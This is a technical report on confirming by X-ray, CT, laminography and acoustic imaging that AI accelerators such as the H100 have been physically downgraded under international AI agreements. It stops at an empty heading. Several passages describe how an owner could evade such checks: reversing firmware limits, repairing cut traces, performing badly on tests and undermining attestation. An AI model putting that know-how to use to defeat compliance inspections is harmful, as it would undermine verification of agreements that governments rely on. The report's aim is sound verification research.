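# Physical inspection techniques for confirming hardware modifications to AI accelerators

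## What an inspector has to confirm about a modified accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in AI data centres. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of these devices, so proposals for international agreements on AI often include controls on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Five would restrict how fast accelerators can exchange data, and two would restrict how fast or how precisely they can calculate.

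A state with more accelerators than an agreement allows could destroy the surplus or keep it in a weaker form, such as with less memory or without the fast connections that let thousands of accelerators work as one machine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen NVIDIA H100 accelerators at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. A downgraded accelerator could still run smaller models, so a state might prefer to keep it. But downgrading is harder to confirm than destruction, because a downgraded accelerator may look just like the original from the outside. Other governments would want evidence that the change was made.

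Physical inspection is one way to confirm that an accelerator has been downgraded. Inspectors look through it with X-rays or ultrasound, or take a few units apart. Engineers already use these techniques to find faults in chips and catch counterfeits, but checking downgraded accelerators would be a new use.

### Inside an H100

The H100 is a useful example because writers on AI governance still use it as a unit of measure and later accelerators share its general layout, although NVIDIA announced it in 2022 and has since released faster products.

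The compute die at the centre of an H100 is a single piece of silicon of about eight square centimetres with 80 billion transistors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it in the same package. Each HBM stack consists of thin memory dies joined by through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical metal connections that pass through the dies. The common 80-gigabyte H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

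The compute die and the stacks rest on the interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that carries data between them. Microbumps, solder joints a few hundredths of a millimetre across, fix each piece to the interposer and conduct its signals. Hardened resin fills the space around them. Few firms can do this work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging process, known as CoWoS, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

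The package substrate sits below the interposer and is a small multi-layer board whose wiring spreads out to a coarser spacing. Solder balls attach the substrate to a larger circuit board, which also carries power components and connectors. A signal on one of the H100's links, the high-speed data connections between accelerators, starts on the compute die, crosses the interposer and the substrate, passes through a solder ball and runs along the circuit board to a connector. Someone could therefore cut a link at several points, some of them within reach of hand tools. Data going to memory crosses only the interposer, and that wiring is sealed inside the package.

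### Removing, disconnecting and disabling

An owner can weaken an accelerator by removing a part, breaking a connection, or switching something off with a fuse or firmware. The choice matters to an inspector because these methods physically change very different amounts of material.

Removing an HBM stack leaves a gap about a centimetre across. It should also leave torn or melted microbumps and resin residue on the interposer, since the stack is unlikely to lift off cleanly. These signs are not quite proof of modification, because an unmodified unit can also have a memory position without working memory. The 80-gigabyte H100, for example, uses five HBM stacks in a design with room for six. To interpret the gap, an inspector needs a reference unit whose construction is known and trusted.

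Cutting a connection leaves every component in place, so the only trace may be a small gap in the metal, perhaps a millimetre long on the circuit board or a few thousandths of a millimetre on the interposer. The size of the gap depends on where the cut is and has little to do with how much performance the accelerator loses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a limit that engineers could enforce by cutting connections. Under this limit, 128 chips keep fast connections with one another but have very little bandwidth to the outside, enough to send out a model's text but too little to join a larger training run. An inspector would have to confirm that some connections are broken, that others are intact, and that no extra path bypasses the cuts.

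Disabling a part leaves the least physical evidence. Manufacturers routinely switch off parts of their own chips. For example, the full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and the main server version has 132 of them enabled. The disabled blocks are still there, with the same kind of transistors and wiring as their neighbours. Where the setting is recorded in a fuse, a one-time programmable element on the die, the only physical difference is in the fuse itself. Restrictions can also be placed in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards, whose firmware and drivers detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A restriction that exists only in firmware is even harder to check by looking, because it changes stored data and not structure, so an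 image of the hardware would look the same with or without it.

### What the inspector has to find out

An inspector examining a batch of supposedly downgraded accelerators has to confirm that the owner changed the inspected unit as declared, that no one could undo the change, and that the owner also changed all the other units.

An image or a teardown gives direct evidence about the unit inspected, but the quality of that evidence depends partly on how specific the declaration is. "Memory reduced by half" could mean missing stacks, cut wires or a fuse setting, and an inspector who does not know which would not know what trace to look for.

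Whether a change can be undone after the inspector leaves depends on the skills, parts and equipment available to the owner. An owner with suitable firmware could lift a firmware limit in minutes. Bridging a cut on a circuit board takes a skilled technician and a soldering station. Replacing a removed HBM stack would take a new stack from one of three suppliers and packaging equipment that few firms have. These expectations are based on how the parts fit together, not on tests, but they suggest that the changes that are hardest to see may also be among the easiest to reverse. Fuses are the likely exception because they are designed to be permanent.

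The methods that give the strongest evidence are slow. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) lists their requirements as specialised facilities, expensive equipment, skilled analysts and substantial time per device. Laboratories usually reserve them for small samples, high-risk batches and parts already under suspicion. An inspector would likewise have to examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the other units from it. The sample can only come from units that the owner has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate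 that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, and an inspector cannot find out what happened to those by examining declared units.

Besides examining an accelerator physically, an inspector can test its performance or use cryptographic attestation. In a performance test, the inspector runs a program and measures how much memory responds or how fast data moves. The result shows only what the unit does at that moment, under that firmware, and an owner might make it perform badly for the test. In cryptographic attestation, the accelerator uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a report on its own configuration. The H100 can do this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes keys fused onto the GPU at manufacture and a start-up process that verifies signed firmware. But NVIDIA designed these features for cloud customers who share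 hardware, and Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that they do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, likewise warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. The main advantage of physical inspection is that it does not depend on the device's report about itself. However, it cannot reveal how the device has been used. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted from prohibited computations. A missing memory stack does leave a trace, so physical inspection is better suited to rules about hardware than to rules about what people run on it.

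### What existing proposals say about tampering

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mention inspectors far more often than inspection methods. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, yet their catalogue of measures has no entry for imaging a chip or taking one apart. Wasil and colleagues, who surveyed ten verification methods, mention inspecting for evidence of chip tampering in one line of a list of data centre checks. They add that inspectors at a factory could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for the required mechanisms, but don't explain how inspectors would check for them. One of their precedents is more helpful. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, which could be used to verify that weapon systems had been converted as well as eliminated,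 and verifying a conversion is similar to verifying that a chip has been downgraded.

In Shavit's inspection procedure, the inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its activity logs, and then checks that nobody has physically tampered with the mechanisms that keep those logs. The tampering check should work because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways an owner could hardly hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. But this assumes the chip is supposed to be intact. On a downgraded accelerator, the agreement requires the damage, so the inspector has to distinguish it from signs of a later repair.

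Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes "tampering detection inspections", in which inspectors choose chips at random by their identifiers, the operator provides access, and the inspectors verify that nobody has tampered with the chips. Baker tentatively estimates that these inspections, together with measures against moving chips to secret sites, would have at least a 90% chance of detecting an attempted violation. That figure assumes that the check itself works. Shavit's and Baker's estimates both imply a fairly quick examination. Shavit supposes that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, which might leave time for a simple X-ray image of each chip but hardly for a teardown. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, which implies that the chips return to service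 afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart give the most optimistic assessment, that verifying non-tampering is easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with", but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. By tamper-evident chips they mean some mix of video surveillance, seals or special packaging, and possibly remote attestation. They expect this to take one to five years to design and put in place, with some versions requiring new chips. Their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of them. Even a good seal shows only that nobody has opened a unit since an inspector sealed it, so inspectors who did not watch the unit being downgraded still have to look inside to confirm that it was.

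According to Ansari, a state with a failure-analysis laboratory could open packages, probe the wiring and edit circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and concludes that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that somebody can find later. Ansari lists "inspection, cross-section analysis, or registry inconsistencies" as ways to find it, without elaborating. The economic argument looks weaker for some downgrades than for the security circuits Ansari has in mind, because reconnecting a cut trace on a circuit board is ordinary repair work that an owner could plausibly repeat thousands of times.

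Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres, factories and storage sites as deployable now. This rating is slightly at odds with one of the works Ansari cites in support, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples to detect possible tampering, and is intended for "treaty-grade" confirmation against well-resourced parties who are actively trying to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged this level not yet feasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They loosely estimate that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

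That judgement applies to the whole level, which also requires tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams. It is weak evidence that no one can yet inspect a sample of chips by cutting them open, since laboratories already do destructive analysis of suspect parts. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss how many samples to destroy or what to look for in them.

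In the later *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2025) come closest to describing a method for confirming that hardware matches its disclosed design. They suggest drawing a random sample of chips, stripping them layer by layer, scanning them and verifying the circuits. They describe all of these steps as technically ambitious and list matching a scanned layout to its design files as an open research problem. They are concerned with vulnerabilities or backdoors hidden among billions of transistors. Confirming that a centimetre-wide memory stack is missing should be far easier than finding one of these, though confirming a fuse setting may not be.

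There appears to be no published protocol for inspecting downgraded accelerators. None of these authors specifies which parts to image, at what resolution, which marks would count as evidence of a declared change, or how often an inspector should expect to be wrong. A protocol might also need frequent revision. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They warn that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months and that inspection procedures would have to keep up. Each new generation of accelerators would probably need new reference units and a new list of things to look for.

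## X-ray and CT imaging of a packaged accelerator

X-ray imaging shows the inside of a package without opening it, which makes it an obvious first check on a downgraded accelerator. A simple X-ray image may be enough to show the gap left by a removed memory stack. Seeing a broken microbump takes far more magnification, which then limits each scan to a small part of the package.

### How an X-ray image forms

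An X-ray machine has a source on one side of the object and a flat digital detector on the other. Each detector pixel measures how much of the beam gets through. For X-rays of a single energy, the intensity follows the attenuation law:

I = I₀ exp(−μt)

Here I₀ is the intensity entering the material, I is the intensity coming out, and t is the material's thickness. The linear attenuation coefficient, μ, measures how strongly the material absorbs and scatters X-rays. The half-value layer, the thickness that stops half the beam, is 0.693/μ. The National Bureau of Standards' *Photon Cross Sections, Attenuation Coefficients, and Energy Absorption Coefficients* (1969) gives both definitions, and the bureau's successor, NIST, publishes coefficients for the first 92 elements.

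Heavier elements generally have much higher coefficients. At 60 kiloelectronvolts (keV), an X-ray energy in the usual range for this work, μ is about 0.75 per centimetre for silicon, 14 for copper and 48 for tin, the main ingredient of solder. The half-value layers are therefore about 9 mm of silicon, 0.5 mm of copper and 0.14 mm of tin. A silicon die 0.775 mm thick removes about 6% of the beam, while a tin bump 0.02 mm thick removes about 9%, so solder and copper stand out in an X-ray image and silicon is nearly transparent. An inspector would locate a die mostly by the metal around it. The transistors and fine wiring on the die are too small for the equipment described here to resolve.

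The image is larger than the object because the beam spreads out from the source, as light does from a small lamp. The magnification M is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to object. For example, *X-ray nano-tomography enables high-resolution investigations from micro-bumps to hybrid bonding* (Dreier, 2024) describes a scan with the sample 3.65 mm from the source and the detector 390 mm from the source. The magnification was about 107, and each detector pixel covered 0.7 micrometres (μm, thousandths of a millimetre) of the sample. Placing the sample closer to the source also saves time, because halving the distance puts four times as many X-rays on the sample.

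Useful magnification has a limit because X-rays come from a small area, the focal spot, rather than a single point. Each part of the spot casts a slightly different shadow, so edges blur. At the scale of the object, the blur is about f(1 − 1/M), where f is the width of the spot and M is the magnification. The blur is negligible when the object lies against the detector and approaches the full width of the spot at high magnification.

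*Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a factory inspection system with a 10 μm spot, the sample 15 cm from the source and the detector 35 cm beyond the sample. The formula gives a blur of 7 μm, which matches the resolution calculated in the paper. The finest detail an operator can separate may be somewhat smaller than the blur. *Revealing the Invisible* (Dreier and Hållstedt, 2025) gives half the spot width as a rule of thumb for this limit. It reports that a 0.3 μm spot could separate lines 0.15 μm wide but not lines 0.1 μm wide. Smaller spots have to run at lower power, so finer images take longer.

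### Computed tomography

An ordinary X-ray image flattens everything along the beam into one picture. In an eight-layer HBM stack, the bumps of all the layers overlap in the image, and those above and below a missing bump can hide the gap. Computed tomography (CT) separates the layers by combining X-ray images taken from many directions.

The operator puts the sample on a turntable, takes an image (a projection), turns the sample by a fraction of a degree and takes another, usually hundreds or thousands of times. A computer then converts each pixel's reading into −ln(I/I₀). By the attenuation law, this number is the sum of μ along the line from the source to that pixel:

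−ln(I/I₀) = ∫ μ dl

Locating the dense material along the line requires such sums from many directions. In the most common method of reconstruction, filtered back-projection, the computer sharpens each projection and spreads its values back along the lines they came from. Where dense material is present, the contributions from different directions add up, and elsewhere they largely cancel out. The result is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the smallest volume elements in the image, each with an estimate of μ. The inspector can view a slice through the grid at any depth.

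Another approach, iterative reconstruction, starts from a trial image, calculates the projections that image would produce, and corrects it until they match the measured ones. Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka (2026), in *High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Imaging of Hybrid Bonding*, report that it gives lower noise and better contrast but takes much longer to compute.

CT works best on small, compact objects, and an accelerator package is wide and flat. The centre of a package 60 mm across must be at least 30 mm from the source for the package to rotate without hitting it. At that distance, the package would receive about 1/68 of the X-ray intensity received by the sample Dreier placed 3.65 mm from the source. When the package is edge-on to the beam, the X-rays must also cross its whole width, including long rows of solder. Laboratories often avoid both problems by cutting out a piece a few millimetres wide,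 which destroys the unit.

### Laminography for flat objects

Laminography is a variant of CT in which a flat object turns in its own plane, like a record on a turntable, while the beam passes through it at a slant. The object's broad face can stay close to the source throughout, which allows high magnification and a strong beam without cutting the object. In *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray*, Gelb, Gul and colleagues (2026) describe a machine that does both CT and laminography. They found that laminography was faster, used a lower radiation dose, and worked on whole circuit boards and 300 mm wafers. They work for the equipment maker Applied Materials, but they acknowledge that CT gives better cross-sections.

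Cross-sections are blurred because the beam never travels along the plane of the object. The scan therefore misses a range of viewing directions, and the reconstruction smears features in depth. *LaminoDiff* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that on a multilayer circuit board, this smearing leaks from one layer into the next, making it hard to tell which layer a feature belongs to or whether a vertical connection is continuous. An inspector looking for a cut link might therefore see a gap in a copper trace clearly from above but be unsure which layer the trace is on.

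The loss seems tolerable for memory. Dreier and Hållstedt (2025) used laminography on an eight-layer HBM stack with 20 μm microbumps and 5 μm TSVs. The horizontal slices clearly showed small voids inside the bumps. The vertical slices had artefacts (patterns produced by the imaging process, not the object) but still showed whether the TSVs lined up.

### Resolution and field of view

A detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a wider view means coarser voxels. If a package 60 mm across fills a detector 3,000 pixels wide, each voxel is 20 μm across. Yahyaei and colleagues recommend that features be two to three times the resolution for accurate interpretation, so the smallest details an inspector could rely on would be perhaps 40 to 60 μm. That is ample for a memory stack, which would be about 500 voxels across, and adequate for the solder bumps of about 100 μm between the interposer and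 the substrate, but too coarse for microbumps.

Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps* gives bump sizes of 20 to 30 μm for HBM3E, the memory in accelerators such as NVIDIA's H200, and an expected size of about 10 μm for HBM4, the next generation. That would be an abrupt drop, since sizes had changed little in several generations. NVIDIA's GV100, a GPU from 2017, already had microbumps of 20 μm between its memory dies and 25 μm between the stack and the interposer.

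An inspector needs 2 μm voxels to put ten across a 20 μm bump, and at that size a 3,000-pixel detector covers only 6 mm at a time. A 10 μm bump would need 1 μm voxels, which would reduce the view to 3 mm. Each view would cover a quarter of the area, so the inspector would need four times as many scans, and each would probably take longer because of the smaller focal spot.

Memory makers are also considering hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder bumps. Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka imaged this kind of joint in an AMD desktop processor, where the pads are 3 μm wide and 9 μm apart. To inspect accelerators with hybrid-bonded memory, an inspector would likely need a resolution of a fraction of a micrometre, which is close to the limit of machines that magnify by geometry alone. Zschech, Chukalina and Bulatov (2025), in *High-resolution X-ray imaging for industrial process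 monitoring and quality control*, put that limit at about 1 μm for typical machines and 0.5 μm or slightly below for recent ones. Gelb and colleagues report about 0.35 μm.

### Scans of HBM and similar packages

Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt (2025) report the most relevant published measurements in *Fast and high resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis*. They used nano-CT, which is CT with voxels well below a micrometre, on a piece of a GPU containing an HBM stack. Dreier identifies the GPU as a GV100. A 30-second overview scan with 2.6 μm voxels was enough to navigate the sample. They then scanned a smaller region with 0.6 μm voxels to look for voids and cracks in the 20 μm microbumps between memory dies.

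Dreier and Hållstedt add that the overview scan could reveal missing or misaligned bumps, and that the finer scan took 75 minutes. A third scan, with 0.4 μm voxels, took six and a quarter hours and showed the internal structure of the TSVs and bumps. Confirming that connections were present therefore took seconds, while examining their condition took an hour or more. An inspector may need only the quick scan unless they suspect that somebody has repaired a joint.

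Scan time depends on the number of projections and the exposure time as well as voxel size. Dreier describes another scan of a GV100 memory stack that had slightly coarser 0.7 μm pixels but took 7.2 hours, because it used 2,600 projections with a 10-second exposure each. Longer exposures reduce noise, so a published scan time is of little use unless the image quality is also known. The Dreier studies come from Excillum, a Swedish company that sells X-ray sources, and probably show what the equipment can do when experts scan a well-prepared sample.

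Yahyaei and colleagues at the University of Florida scanned an NVIDIA Tesla P100, a 2016 accelerator that uses the same CoWoS packaging process as the H100, at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 μm. Even the finer scan did not resolve the interposer wiring just beneath the microbumps. If an owner disconnected memory by cutting that wiring, a scan like this would probably miss the cut.

*Advanced X-ray Imaging Technologies for 3D ICs* (Yun, 2024) reports laminography scans of an intact die. A 12-minute scan with 2.5 μm voxels covered 7.35 by 5.75 mm, while a 30-minute scan with 0.5 μm voxels covered only 1.47 by 1.15 mm. Yun founded Sigray, which makes the laminography system, so these are a seller's figures.

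| Sample | Method | Voxel size | Area scanned | Scan time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of a GPU with HBM | CT | 2.6 μm | Whole piece, a few mm wide | 30 s | Dreier and colleagues |
| Same piece | CT | 0.6 μm | Part of the piece | 75 min | Dreier and Hållstedt |
| Same piece | CT | 0.4 μm | Part of the piece | 6.25 h | Dreier and Hållstedt |
| Intact die | Laminography | 2.5 μm | 7.35 × 5.75 mm | 12 min | Yun |
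| Intact die | Laminography | 0.5 μm | 1.47 × 1.15 mm | 30 min | Yun |
| Cylinder cut from an AMD processor | CT | 0.2 μm | Within a 0.5 mm cylinder | 2.9 h | Dreier and colleagues |
| AMD processor, circuit board removed | Laminography | 0.15 μm | Small region | About 8 h | Dreier and colleagues |

The last two rows come from a direct comparison of CT and laminography by Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka, who found the image quality comparable and concluded that laminography allows fully non-destructive imaging. But they had cut out the processor and removed the circuit board from its back before laminography, so the sample was not an intact product. None of the sources for these measurements reports scanning an entire accelerator package finely enough to examine its microbumps.

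### How long one accelerator would take

By a rough estimate from Yun's figures, scanning all of a 60 mm square package would take about 17 hours with 2.5 μm voxels and 44 days with 0.5 μm voxels. The package's area of 3,600 square millimetres would need about 85 scans at the coarser setting and 2,130 at the finer one. These totals leave out set-up time and the overlap needed to join neighbouring scans, and they assume that imaging works as well on a complete package as it did on Yun's die.

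Inspectors would not need to scan the whole package that finely. A single memory position, about 10 mm square, would take four of the larger scans, or 48 minutes, and six positions would take nearly five hours. At 0.5 μm, one position would take 63 scans and more than 31 hours. Shavit assumes that one inspector could verify about four chips per working day. Given these times, that rate looks compatible with taking a coarse image of each package and scanning one memory position more closely, but not with scanning all the memory in detail.

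Inspectors could save time by starting with a coarse scan and then zooming in. Yun shows this on an intact 50 by 100 mm circuit board, with successive scans at resolutions of 8, 4 and 0.5 μm. Brad Perkins of the inspection company Nordson, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*, says that chip manufacturers cannot spend an hour on every chip and that a single angled image is much faster than a full reconstruction. Angled images might also suit an inspector who only needs to know whether a stack is there.

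Image analysis is unlikely to be the bottleneck. Comet's *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* reports that software identified and measured 1,275 microbumps and 1,680 voids from the 75-minute scan of the GPU sample. In another of Yun's examples, software classified 1,187 solder joints in under six minutes and found that 575 had not bonded properly. However, engineers built this software to find manufacturing defects and would have to adapt and test it before anyone relied on it to recognise deliberate changes.

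### Heat sinks and dense metal

Accelerators in servers sit beneath a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, often made of copper, and some packages also have a metal lid. Three millimetres of copper would let through only about 1.4% of a 60 keV beam. At 100 keV, it would let through about 29%, but a 20 μm tin bump would be harder to see because it would remove only about 2.4% of the beam instead of 9%. The owner would probably have to remove the cooling hardware for any inspection finer than checking for a missing stack.

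The package's own metal can also distort the image. X-ray tubes produce a range of energies, and dense metal removes the low-energy X-rays first, leaving a beam that penetrates more easily. This effect is called beam hardening. Image reconstruction assumes that each material has a single value of μ, so beam hardening can create dark bands or streaks near dense objects. Yahyaei and colleagues say it usually occurs around the large bumps between the interposer and the substrate. Perkins also describes noise from the many layers and interfaces in packages with stacked memory. Operators try to reduce this noise by changing the energy, power and exposure time.

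A manufacturer can tolerate an occasional false alarm from an artefact, but in an arms control inspection a dark streak could be mistaken for a cut and lead to a wrong accusation, or hide a repaired cut and lead to a missed violation. Scanning a reference unit on the same machine with the same settings should help, because artefacts caused by the design would appear in both images, while a real difference in construction would appear in only one.

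### Portable and laboratory equipment

The fine scans described above need a tiny focal spot, precise positioning and a machine that stays still for minutes or hours. They are laboratory measurements, so the parties would have to either ship the accelerators to a machine or install one near the data centre.

Portable X-ray sources, such as those used to check welds and pipes, typically have focal spots of around a millimetre. They can still give a fairly sharp image if the accelerator lies almost against the detector. With the accelerator 600 mm from a 1 mm spot and 10 mm in front of the detector, the blur formula gives only about 16 μm. The detector's pixels, commonly 100 μm or more in portable models, then limit the resolution because there is almost no magnification. Such a set-up could probably show details of 0.2 to 0.3 mm.

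That should be enough to find a missing memory stack, and perhaps a millimetre-long cut in a circuit board if other copper layers do not hide it. It would not show individual microbumps. This is an estimate from geometry, which a trial on real accelerators could check. If the estimate is correct, inspectors could use portable equipment to screen many units on site and send a few to a laboratory.

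### Radiation damage to inspected units

X-rays can damage a chip by leaving trapped electric charge in its insulating layers, which matters if the inspected accelerator goes back into service. In flash memory, which stores data as electric charge, radiation can change the stored bits. In DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, it can increase leakage and shorten how long a cell holds its data.

Engineers measure the dose in rads, where 100 rads equal one gray. *Minimising radiation doses* gives approximate damage thresholds for commercial parts: 5,000 to 15,000 rads for flash, 15,000 to 50,000 for DRAM and 15,000 to 70,000 for microprocessors. Exceeding a threshold only raises the probability of failures across a production run. Newer memory designs may be more or less sensitive, so these figures are only a starting point for HBM.

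A brief X-ray image delivers a dose far below these thresholds. According to the trade publisher I-Connect007, a typical inspection takes under a second and delivers 35 milliroentgens, or a few hundredths of a rad in air. But some flash memory is much more sensitive than the general thresholds imply. Gadlage, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of X-Ray Exposure on a Triple-Level-Cell NAND Flash*, found errors after only 50 rads, which their X-ray source delivered in a few seconds. That type of flash stores three bits in each cell, so a small change in charge can alter the data.

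Long CT scans pose a greater risk. If "a few seconds" in that experiment meant five, the dose rate was about 10 rads per second. At that rate, a 12-minute scan would deliver 7,200 rads and a 75-minute scan would deliver 45,000 rads, which is near the top of the DRAM range. Dose rates vary widely between machines, so this calculation shows only that damage is plausible and that inspectors would need to measure the dose. Scanning neighbouring regions one after another could also expose the same memory more than once.

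The flash on an accelerator board usually holds firmware and is generally of a sturdier type than the one Gadlage and colleagues tested. If a scan corrupted the firmware, the owner could often reload it. Damage to the HBM would be harder to repair because the stacks are sealed into the package. According to an SMT007 Magazine article on DRAM and X-ray inspection, latent damage is possible but likely to affect only a small percentage of parts.

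Operators can reduce the dose in several ways. *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly*, by Gupta, Chng and colleagues, found that the circuit board is an effective shield, which suggests sending the beam through the board before it reaches the memory. Metal filters remove low-energy X-rays, many of which would be absorbed by the chip and add little to the image. Operators can also switch off the beam while the machine moves, or use laminography instead of CT.

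Even with these precautions, an owner might blame the inspection if a returned accelerator fails months later. A record of the dose and a memory test before and after each scan would help settle such a dispute, although neither could rule out latent damage. For the longest scans, it might be simpler to use units that the inspectors plan to destroy anyway.

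## Acoustic microscopy of layers and bonds

Scanning acoustic microscopy (SAM) uses ultrasound to image the layers inside a package. It delivers no radiation dose and is good at finding thin gaps between layers that should be bonded, which X-rays often miss. Replacing a memory stack could easily leave such gaps. However, SAM works poorly on stacks of many thin layers, such as HBM, and this is its main limitation here.

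### How an echo reveals a gap

The operator puts the accelerator in water, because air carries ultrasound badly. A transducer above it turns an electrical pulse into a short burst of sound, and a lens focuses the burst on a small spot inside the package. At each boundary between two materials, part of the sound reflects and the rest continues. The transducer records the echoes, moves a step sideways and repeats until it has covered the area.

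The depth d of a boundary can be calculated from the delay t of its echo. *Scanning acoustic microscopy for material evaluation* (Yu, 2020) gives the relation as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of sound in the material and the 2 accounts for the return trip. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,430 metres per second, so the echo from the underside of a compute die 0.775 mm thick arrives 184 nanoseconds after the echo from its top.

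The strength of the echo depends on acoustic impedance, Z, which is a material's density multiplied by its speed of sound. *Scanning Acoustic Microscopy (SAM)*, a study of defects in medical ultrasound probes, gives the reflected share of the amplitude as:

R = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

Here Z₁ belongs to the material the sound is leaving and Z₂ to the one it meets. In millions of kilograms per square metre per second, Z is about 19.6 for silicon, 6.5 for a typical moulding compound (the hardened resin around the dies) and 0.0004 for air. This gives:

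Silicon to moulding compound: R = (6.5 − 19.6)/(6.5 + 19.6) ≈ −0.50

Silicon to air: R = (0.0004 − 19.6)/(0.0004 + 19.6) ≈ −1.00

The minus sign means that the reflected wave is inverted. Squaring R gives the share of the energy that is reflected. A good bond between silicon and resin reflects about 25%, while an air gap reflects nearly all of it and so appears bright. The contrast is greater where silicon meets copper. *3D imaging with Scanning Acoustic Microscopy* (Wolf, Leipner and colleagues, 2025) uses R = 0.39 for a good bond between these two materials and −1 for a delamination (a place where two layers have separated), so the echo from a delamination is both stronger and inverted.

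The gap can be much thinner than the wavelength. For a layer of thickness d between two pieces of the same material, the share of the amplitude that gets through is:

T = 1/√(1 + ¼(Z₁/Z₂ − Z₂/Z₁)² sin²(2πd/λ))

Z₂ and the wavelength λ are those of the layer. At 100 megahertz (MHz), 0.1 μm of air between two pieces of silicon lets through about 0.02% of the amplitude, while the same thickness of water lets through about 96%. A crack that reaches the edge of the package could therefore fill with water during the scan and nearly disappear from the image.

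### Frequency and penetration

Higher frequencies show finer detail but do not reach as deep. The wavelength is the speed of sound divided by the frequency, which in silicon comes to 77 μm at 110 MHz and 8.4 μm at 1 gigahertz (GHz). *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a flaw larger than half a wavelength is very likely to show up. For a thin gap, the rule applies to its width, which would need to be about 38 μm at 110 MHz and 4 μm at 1 GHz.

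Yu lists penetration depths of 2.2 mm at 110 MHz, enough to pass through a whole compute die, and only 0.025 mm at 1 GHz, which reaches just the top few per cent of it. HBM microbumps, at 20 to 30 μm, are too small to resolve at 110 MHz and mostly too deep to reach at 1 GHz. An intermediate frequency might show whether a bump is there. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues cite a resolution of 10 to 15 μm for a 300 MHz transducer.

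Their review also describes using gigahertz SAM to find voids as thin as 0.1 μm in hybrid bonds. But laboratories often have to thin or etch away part of a package before using these frequencies, and the review describes such inspection as semi-destructive. An inspector who wants to return the accelerator would be limited to lower frequencies and coarser images.

### Scan types

In reflection mode, one transducer both sends the pulse and receives the echoes. An A-scan graphs echo strength against time at a single spot. A line of A-scans makes a B-scan, which shows a vertical slice through the package. For a C-scan, the operator selects a narrow window of time, called a gate, and maps the echo strength within it across the whole area to produce a horizontal image of one layer.

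Transmission mode uses a second transducer on the far side of the sample. A gap anywhere along the path blocks the ultrasound, so one scan covers every depth but does not show which layer has the gap. *Comparison of Anodic and Au-Au Thermocompression Si-Wafer Bonding Methods* used this mode at 15 MHz to find voids wider than 200 μm between bonded silicon wafers. The mode would probably suit a loose package better than one soldered to a circuit board, where the board and the parts on it would obstruct the ultrasound.

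An inspector might start with an A-scan to find the main echoes. For an unfamiliar sample, Yu recommends then taking a series of C-scans at evenly spaced depths. A B-scan through anything odd would then show how deep it goes. Whitney (2020), writing from a US Navy laboratory in *SAM Theory and Case Studies in Reliability and Counterfeit Detection*, says that choosing the scan settings and interpreting the images is still as much an art as a science. Two governments using different settings could get different images of the same accelerator, so they would do well to agree on the settings beforehand.

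### What SAM adds to X-rays

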